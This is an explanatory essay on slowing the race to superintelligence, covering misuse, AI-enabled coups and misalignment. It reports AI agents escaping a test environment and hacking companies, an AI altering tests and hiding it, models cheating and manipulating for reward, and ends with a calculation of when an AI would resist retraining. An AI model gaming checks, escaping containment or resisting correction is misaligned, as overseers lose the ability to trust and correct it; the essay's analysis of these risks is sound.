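# The case for slowing the race to superintelligence and building narrow AI instead

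## The argument and its terms

Several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. Many AI researchers, and some heads of those companies, argue that the competition to build it carries a substantial chance of catastrophe and that development should slow down. Some of them also propose building systems that each do one job instead. They argue that such systems could provide most of what people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines, so nobody has to build general, autonomous systems soon, or at all. Opponents range from people who think superintelligence is not coming to people who want it quickly, either because it might cure diseases or because a rival state might otherwise get it first.

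### Terms

Narrow AI is built for one domain or a small set of tasks, like the spam filter in an email program. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of mental task without being rebuilt for each. A chatbot, for example, can draft a complaint to a landlord and then explain a tax form. The terms describe how many kinds of task a system can do and have little to do with how well it does them. A chess program on a phone is very narrow, but it plays better than any human.

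An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools with little supervision. For example, a system that compares fares, buys a ticket and reschedules a conflicting appointment is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests flights is not.

Compute is the computation used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A phone uses a little compute to recognise its owner's face, while training a leading model can occupy a data centre for months. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, who estimates that effective compute for AI has grown tenfold or more a year over the past decade. Effective compute includes gains in efficiency, so halving the arithmetic needed for a result counts the same as doubling the arithmetic available.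 Better chips gave about 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year, and better training algorithms added a factor of three to six. Rising investment also contributed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use the term for AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They mention that a few writers think it has already arrived. Such an AI could do a company's accounts, draft its contracts and fix its software, each as well as a very good specialist.

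*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Genewein sets a higher bar, requiring AI to reliably beat large groups of specialists at work that takes people years. An everyday comparison is a phone chess program that outperforms people by as much in law, biology and persuasion as it does in chess. The choice of definition matters because a ban on superintelligence would cover far more systems if the threshold were outperforming a single expert rather than a whole research institute.

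Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then does the same. People use the term in two ways, which causes much confusion. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reserves it for AI that designs its own successor with no human involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applies it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation, and says this is starting to happen across the industry. Both usages are defensible, so it helps to say "full" recursive self-improvement when no human takes part.

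### The premises

The whole case comes to six claims:

1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. It could lead to catastrophe by several pathways. People could misuse AI to do serious harm or to seize power, states could go to war over it, or systems with goals their developers did not intend could escape human control.
3. A race, in which companies or states speed up for fear that a rival will get there first, raises the chance of catastrophe.
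4. Slowing down would lower that chance at an acceptable cost.
5. Slowing down is feasible.
6. Narrow AI could supply much of the benefit.

The claim about timing relies on measured trends. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks and then has the models try them. A curve fitted to the results gives the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines as the model's 50% time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, which amounts to an eightfold rise in a year.

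AI that can complete long coding tasks is still far from superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about how much progress on those tasks tells us about when superintelligence will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and perhaps in 2027, though he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which Rendall and colleagues would call AGI. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened since then, but forecasts vary so widely that they support only the claim that superintelligence "may come soon".

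Anyone who accepts the claims about timing, danger, racing, cost and feasibility has a case for slowing down, even if they doubt that narrow AI could supply the benefits. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, argues for a slowdown without proposing narrow AI as a substitute for superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look*, the project's researchers want a verified slowdown between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, with companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely" towards it in the meantime.

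Other people also accept some of the argument's claims and reject others. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the danger lies with the people who control the software, so she rejects the claim about timing but keeps a version of the worry about misuse. Amodei used to reject the claim that delay would help. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objects on grounds of feasibility. It argues that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone, which is an objection that even someone who fully accepts the claims about danger could make.

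The claims are connected, though. If narrow AI can deliver the medicines, people give up less by waiting for superintelligence, so those who believe in narrow AI can accept a slowdown more easily. Whether a slowdown is feasible depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing and pausing, and find that pausing can serve each state's own interest once both consider losing control bad enough. They concede that the room for such an arrangement currently looks limited.

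### Who makes the case, and what they ask for

Four public statements cover most of the positions in this debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Roussel and colleagues put the number of signatories at over 30,000, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The statement proposed no particular remedy, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign.

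In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a much stronger demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported building it. It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The AI Safety Newsletter lists five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and political figures from the left and right.

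Both conditions must be met before the ban lifts, but the text doesn't specify what would satisfy them or who would decide. The ban could be permanent if "consensus" is read strictly, or end fairly soon if it is read loosely. The statement itself also doesn't mention narrow AI. The suggestion that AI tools could supply the benefits appears in the introduction above it and in the Future of Life Institute's press release, so people who signed the statement did not necessarily endorse narrow AI.

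The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", dated 28 July 2026, came from employees of the AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories from the leading laboratories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the text. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

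The employees write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they ask for neither a stop nor a pause. They leave open when anyone should use these methods and institutions to slow research.

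A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI paused some of its training. In September Amodei went further than the employees' letter and wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. By pacing he means that companies take adequate time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so, not that development halts.

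Amodei signed the extinction statement and the employees' letter, but he still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 was a bad idea, which shows how much the demands differ.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The most striking results of 2026 come from mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The following week Common Dreams still called the claim unverified. By 27 November VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described the proof as machine-verified. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. VentureBeat adds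 that people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research rewards the same kind of persistent work on well-defined problems.

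Other tests show similar unevenness. In an experiment from August to November, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), also on iXBT, compares 202 of them with similar papers by people. The AI studies scored 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers, but 7.05 for novelty, against 7.45. Both judges were AI systems, so the scores deserve some caution. In November, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI, judged the designs themselves and found none useful. The title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the situation fairly.

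Laboratories report that AI now does a good deal of AI research. Anthropic says that in August Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Patel cites this figure along with similar ones from OpenAI. METR's outside check is stronger evidence, since companies have reasons to overstate what their products can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and they attribute most of the current acceleration to AI.

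The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AI is very likely speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but the size of the speedup is uncertain.

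None of this is a self-sustaining loop, in which each generation of models would speed up the next without people steering the work. Human researchers remain in control at Anthropic and use the models mostly as assistants. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

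## Misuse by attackers and authoritarian control

Two of the pathways to catastrophe don't depend on AI having goals of its own. Someone could use AI to do enormous harm, for example with a biological weapon, or a small group could use it to take power and keep it. In both cases the AI does what its users want, so making AI follow instructions more reliably wouldn't prevent the catastrophe and might even contribute to it.

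### The chain from intent to harm

A catastrophic attack with AI's help can succeed only if someone wants to carry it out, gets access to a capable model, gains an ability from the model that they didn't have before, and overcomes the defences.

AI probably changes intent the least, because few people want to kill on a huge scale and a chatbot is unlikely to change that. Access to expertise has become much easier, since someone who once had to persuade a specialist to help can now ask a chatbot. Most of the disagreement is about how much the model adds to an attacker's ability. AI also changes defence, because the people who guard a network or track an outbreak can use the same models as the attackers.

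In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writes that state-backed research groups were among those the company caught. The cautious phrase "could support" covers a lot of research that people also do for medicine or defence, so the disclosure falls short of the weapons-building in Leong's headline. Still, warnings about misuse often feature an amateur, whereas these users were trained scientists, some of them backed by a state.

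AI companies try to prevent misuse by restricting access to their strongest models. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for approved organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable has classifiers, programs that screen requests, which block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work such as writing code that exploits a flaw. A weaker model answers the blocked requests instead.

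The filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that harmful and beneficial uses are often difficult to tell apart, because the skills that help someone develop a treatment also help someone develop a weapon. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the protection is just as robust, but that is the company's own judgement.

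Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that this lapse lasted 11 months and that Anthropic has since downgraded the verdict it gave in February. Contractors are less worrying than anonymous strangers, but the episode shows that a company can have a good filter and still fail to use it everywhere.

Attackers can bypass the filters by stealing the model. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic doesn't currently think such states are making this a priority. In the long run, access may be impossible to control. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people develop even superintelligence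 on widely available hardware. If they are right, restricting access mainly gives people time to build other defences.

### Amateurs in the laboratory

The best experiment on whether AI helps amateurs do laboratory biology is mostly reassuring, at least about the models of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

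The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main result, which the researchers chose in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

AI users did somewhat better on the smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter and with AI more than doubling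 it.

Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to do the work by hand. Over the eight weeks, AI users lost some faith in the models, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and a beginner is unlikely to notice such errors.

The finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also differed from a real attack. A real attacker would face more obstacles, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one project. But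 a real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, work in a team and use a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Experts and Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models suggest that they give more help with chemical and biological weapons, mostly to people who already have some relevant knowledge. The company measures the danger against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

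In its June system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic found it difficult to say whether the model passed CB-1 and treated it as though it did. By September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". The ability is also spreading to cheaper models. In June Anthropic considered Sonnet 5's help to unskilled attackers limited, but it released the next version, Sonnet 5.5, with the protections it uses for models it treats as having CB-1 capabilities. Even Opus 5, which now answers the biology questions that Fable blocks, counts as CB-1 for safety purposes.

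Anthropic says that none of these models has crossed CB-2, but it called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

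The result is striking, but the test was very small. Every pair had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it, and the teams only had to produce plans. Anthropic's other tests found weaknesses that would matter a great deal in practice. Mythos 5 was poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. It made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. The chemical attacks that test teams devised with it looked plausible on paper but depended on unchecked physics and on scaling up production, which involved problems the model couldn't solve. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 doesn't replace most kinds of world-class expertise but can probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially raise its chance of success.

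ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company policies, notes that the earlier version of the CB-2 threshold focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires the model to stand in for a world-leading specialist, which is a higher bar on a plain reading. A model that materially helps expert teams would look much closer to reaching the threshold under the old wording. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an update. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the finding depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with human experts. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knows of dates from May.

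Hong and colleagues' trial and Anthropic's tests are compatible. In the trial, beginners often couldn't get good answers from the models. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, people with more expertise benefited more from the model, though those with less still did significantly better than a control group with only the internet. For now, AI seems to help a competent team more than a lone amateur.

### From an attack to a global catastrophe

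A weapon built with AI's help would cause a global catastrophe only if it worked outside the laboratory and reached an enormous number of people before anyone contained it. The harm from a chemical weapon depends on how much of it the attacker can make and disperse, and this is where Mythos 5's plans had problems. A pathogen copies itself, so a single release could in principle be enough, which is why biology dominates the discussion of misuse.

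Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He has in mind agents that are out of control, but a criminal with equally capable agents could presumably try the same thing. That much damage would be terrible, but it is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. To become a global catastrophe, a cyberattack would have to set off something worse. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that an adversary's AI could threaten the systems states use to command their nuclear weapons.

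The stronger argument for taking misuse seriously is that AI could give dangerous skills to people who want to use them. Very few of the people who would like to kill millions now know how to do it. Those who do know mostly work for universities, companies and states, which have good reasons not to release a plague that would also kill their own people. If a model lets anyone with a science degree do what once took years of training, the number of capable people grows from a few specialists to many millions, who are far more likely to include somebody who wants to use the skill. With that many people, even a small increase in each person's chance of success would matter a lot.

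This argument only works if AI gives amateurs real help. The trial didn't find that the models of 2025 did, but Anthropic's CB-1 judgement implies that the models of 2026 do. That judgement relies largely on planning exercises and knowledge tests, so repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than running more of these exercises and tests.

The usual reply is that defenders gain too, and in software they clearly do. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software flaws already published by others. Some of those flaws may have been in its training data, so the work on Firefox is better evidence. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the browser, says that each round of fixes with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still did about twice as well as Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of bug discovery.

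A program has a finite number of bugs, so a defender who keeps fixing them should eventually gain the advantage over attackers. Until then, each stronger model finds bugs that the last one missed, so it matters a great deal who gets the model first. That is the case for giving companies like Mozilla early access. Early access does less for a hospital that runs ten-year-old software and rarely installs updates.

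Defence in biology is slower. The rice exercise suggests that AI can shorten the planning of a defence from months to a couple of days, but people still have to test, produce and distribute a vaccine or resistant crop. An attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think AI could favour the attacker for reasons like this. Others recommend steering AI development towards technologies that favour defenders, though Rendall and colleagues think more research is needed to establish whether this is possible.

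Anthropic concluded, with significant uncertainty, that the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons is low with Mythos 5 but higher than with any previous model. That seems a fair summary of the evidence on misuse generally. It gives some support to a slowdown, because biological defences take years to build. It's a weaker argument for banning superintelligence, because the models that worry Anthropic already exist and are nowhere near superintelligent, and people could also misuse narrow systems that specialise in biology.

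### Why rulers need other people

The fear about AI and dictatorship is that a ruler with good enough machines would no longer need people to carry out orders. Rulers now depend on police to make arrests, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep power stations running, and all of them can refuse. In March 1920, a coup in Berlin collapsed within days because workers went on strike and civil servants wouldn't cooperate.

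*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. They could overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it treats them or the part of the population they come from too badly. They can also refuse particular orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd. AI that does their work weakens both restraints. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue that AI could carry out the key functions of the state at a dictator's command.

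Several things could interfere with this. Policing and fighting are physical work, so a ruler would need capable robots and autonomous weapons as well as software. At least at first, people would still have to make the chips and maintain the data centres, and they could refuse too. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers' consciences provide. But whoever controls the training decides what the AI refuses, and Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests.

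*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with advanced AI surveillance might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had already warned in 2018 that automatic processing of images and sound would let states handle far more intelligence than human analysts can, and use it to suppress debate. States could also analyse social networks to find influential people, then bribe them or target them with disinformation.

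The 2018 report illustrates this with a fictional man who writes angry posts online, buys materials for a protest and then gets a visit from an official, who tells him that nobody can argue with 99.9% accuracy. But a system that accurate is still wrong about one person in a thousand. In a country of 50 million people with 100 real plotters, it would flag about 50,000 innocent people along with the plotters. A democracy would find that intolerable, but a dictator might not mind, since the fear of a false accusation also keeps people quiet.

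The mechanism is plausible, but this part of the case rests mainly on reasoning about how states work. AI could be dangerous without replacing every soldier and official. If it let a ruler manage with a tenth of the present police force, the ruler could keep the most loyal officers and pay them very well.

### Coups with few conspirators

Most coups need many people, any of whom might talk or back out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a small group seize power. A head of state might order AI systems to do what human officers would refuse to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that others could take over the AI that controls an automated military, through political subversion, a cyberattack, or backdoors and instructions that insiders hide in it.

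The plotters could also work at an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers how companies use their own models before release, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system. Without oversight, they could use it for their own purposes and gradually gather power. Outsiders who stole the system could try the same.

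Nobody has shown that any current model could carry out a coup, and METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own suggests that the necessary level is some way off. But access is already unequal. Anthropic limits the full abilities of its best model to approved organisations because it fears misuse. That is a sensible precaution against attackers, but the same policy with a much more powerful model would give a few people abilities that nobody else could match. So measures against misuse can concentrate power further. Open release gives everyone the means to resist a coup, but also the means to attack.

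An AI-assisted coup might not leave the plotters in charge. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected to treating a human takeover as though it simply made an AI takeover less likely. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI handed them power as planned, that would be good evidence that it was doing what its makers intended, but if it didn't, the plotters would already have removed the people best placed to stop it.

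### A lead that lasts

A state or company could also gain lasting control of the world just by staying ahead. A technological lead normally fades as others catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two groups that follow the same growth curve, with one further along it.

If the leader is one year ahead and both economies double every year, the leader is always twice as large. But growth might speed up, so that an economy doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third. The same one-year lead then makes the leader twice as large, then four times, then eight times, even though the follower's growth is also speeding up. The leader could also use its temporary advantage to claim unexploited resources, file patents on an enormous scale or shape international rules in its favour.

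Superintelligence might also bring military power. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, which currently stops one great power from dictating to another. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Sceptics of fast growth add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

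These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive. They're less convincing for a lead of several years during very fast growth. Governments may also act on the fear of a decisive lead whether or not one is possible.

### Racing to stay ahead of dictators

If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, democracies have a strong reason to build it before any dictatorship does. According to Rendall and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he wanted the United States to compete fiercely for a healthy lead. It could then use part of that lead to work on safety, and its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Amodei shares this concern, writing that not building AI may leave it to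 authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless.

Rendall and colleagues agree that the fear of permanent dictatorship is reasonable but think racing is a poor answer. An American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in America. Racing also assumes that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also relies on an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. They add that racing encourages secrecy. Secrecy could also make a coup easier, because very few people would know what the AI can do or whose orders it follows.

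Someone who favours racing could argue that democracies have courts, elections and a free press, so a future dictator at home is a smaller danger than a government that is already authoritarian. That may well be right about the next few years. But democratic institutions protect people best while governments need human cooperation, and superintelligence might end that need. Courts depend on officials to enforce their rulings, and elections depend on losers leaving office because nobody will obey them if they stay. A leader with an obedient AI workforce could ignore court rulings and election results.

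It is also unclear how much of a race there is with China. Rendall and colleagues don't see the levels of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China's public behaviour doesn't obviously suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it is racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. However, public behaviour is limited evidence about a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also accept that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

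The fear of an authoritarian lead is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against slowing down together, because a slowdown that binds both sides leaves the gap between them roughly where it was. Following this reasoning, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate with each other, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can. He thinks companies could pace development without giving up America's lead. An agreement with authoritarian governments would need a way to check compliance, and whoever checked and enforced it would gain power.

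## Misalignment and loss of control

People could lose control of AI even if nobody intends to do harm with it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace important AI systems. One possible cause is misalignment, where an AI has goals or tendencies that its developers didn't intend. Misalignment doesn't always lead to loss of control. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned if its developers wanted honest answers, but the company can still retrain it or take it offline. People can also lose control to AI that does exactly what they ask, if they hand over so many decisions that they can't go back to making them themselves.

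Better training might give AI the goals its developers intended, but it wouldn't stop people from gradually handing decisions to obedient systems. It could even speed that up, because people delegate more to machines they trust. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would provide, whether or not it escapes anyone's control. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He also argues that much alignment research, however well-intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic abilities.

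### How training could produce unintended goals

Developers build a modern AI by adjusting a huge set of numbers, a little at a time, in whatever direction improves its results, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe this as growing AI rather than crafting it. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* add that AI therefore violates many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. Most people assume, for example, that an engineer can look inside a machine and see why it did something.

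A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which mostly means learning to imitate people. Developers then set it tasks, such as fixing a program, and reinforce whatever it did when it got a good result. Some critics thought the imitation made dangerous goals unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* summarises their argument that language models only predict words, so a model told to imitate a nice person will be nice.

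Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in their 2025 forecast *AI 2027* that this reassurance was temporary. Companies wanted agents, so they would train models to succeed at tasks, and that training would give the models goals. A model's goal might be to finish its current task, to repeat the kinds of action that had worked before, or to gain abilities that help with tasks in general.

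An AI has a goal, in this sense, if it keeps finding ways to reach the same result when circumstances change. A chess program has the goal of checkmate because it finds a new route whenever its opponent blocks the old one. People can predict what the program will do without settling whether it is conscious.

Developers can only reward what they can measure. Someone who asks an AI to fix a bug wants working software, but an automatic training system typically checks only whether the software passes a set of tests. The AI can pass by fixing the bug or by changing the tests, and if nobody notices, both earn the same reward. When changing the tests is easier, training strengthens that habit. In an interview with Persuasion, Soares mentions users who caught an AI doing this. The AI admitted the mistake, then changed the tests again and hid what it had done. He concludes that the AI in some sense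 knew what its users wanted and did something else.

Developers can try to stop a model from cheating by penalising it, but they can only penalise the cheating they catch. If a company's checks catch 90 out of every 100 attempts, training discourages those 90 and still rewards the other 10. The model could learn to be honest or learn to cheat in ways the checks miss, and its scores would look equally good in both cases.

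Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that models trained for high scores increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise this, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes promising but partial. Christiano helped invent one of the main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he expects even this method to break down at some point. One reason is that people can't reliably rate work they don't understand.

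Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. After the researcher Owain Evans and his team gave a language model some narrow training, it began to praise dictators and offer malicious advice, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*. Evans calls this emergent misalignment. The change was obvious from the model's answers, so developers would easily catch this particular failure, but it is still good evidence that they can't yet predict what a model will learn from its training.

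### Why a capable AI might resist correction

An AI that cheats on tests is mostly a nuisance as long as people can correct it. The more worrying claim is that a capable AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

An AI might run a shipping company with the goal of maximising its profits over ten years. If the owners decide in the third year to retrain it to cut pollution instead, and the retraining would badly damage profits, a plan that avoids the retraining scores better by the AI's current goal. The AI can favour that plan without fearing death or loving power. Avoiding retraining helps with nearly any goal, as do money, computing power and influence. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

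Suppose an AI can achieve V, measured by its own goal, if nobody corrects it, and v if it accepts correction. If resistance works with probability p, and failed resistance leaves the AI with nothing, then resisting is the better choice for the AI only when p × V is greater than v. For example, if correction would halve what the AI could achieve, it should resist only when its chance of success is above 50%.

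A weak AI with bad goals would therefore cooperate, just as one with good goals would. This is why some researchers find good behaviour by today's models less reassuring than one might expect. The difference would appear only once an AI was capable enough to win a conflict with humans, and by then people might be unable to stop it.
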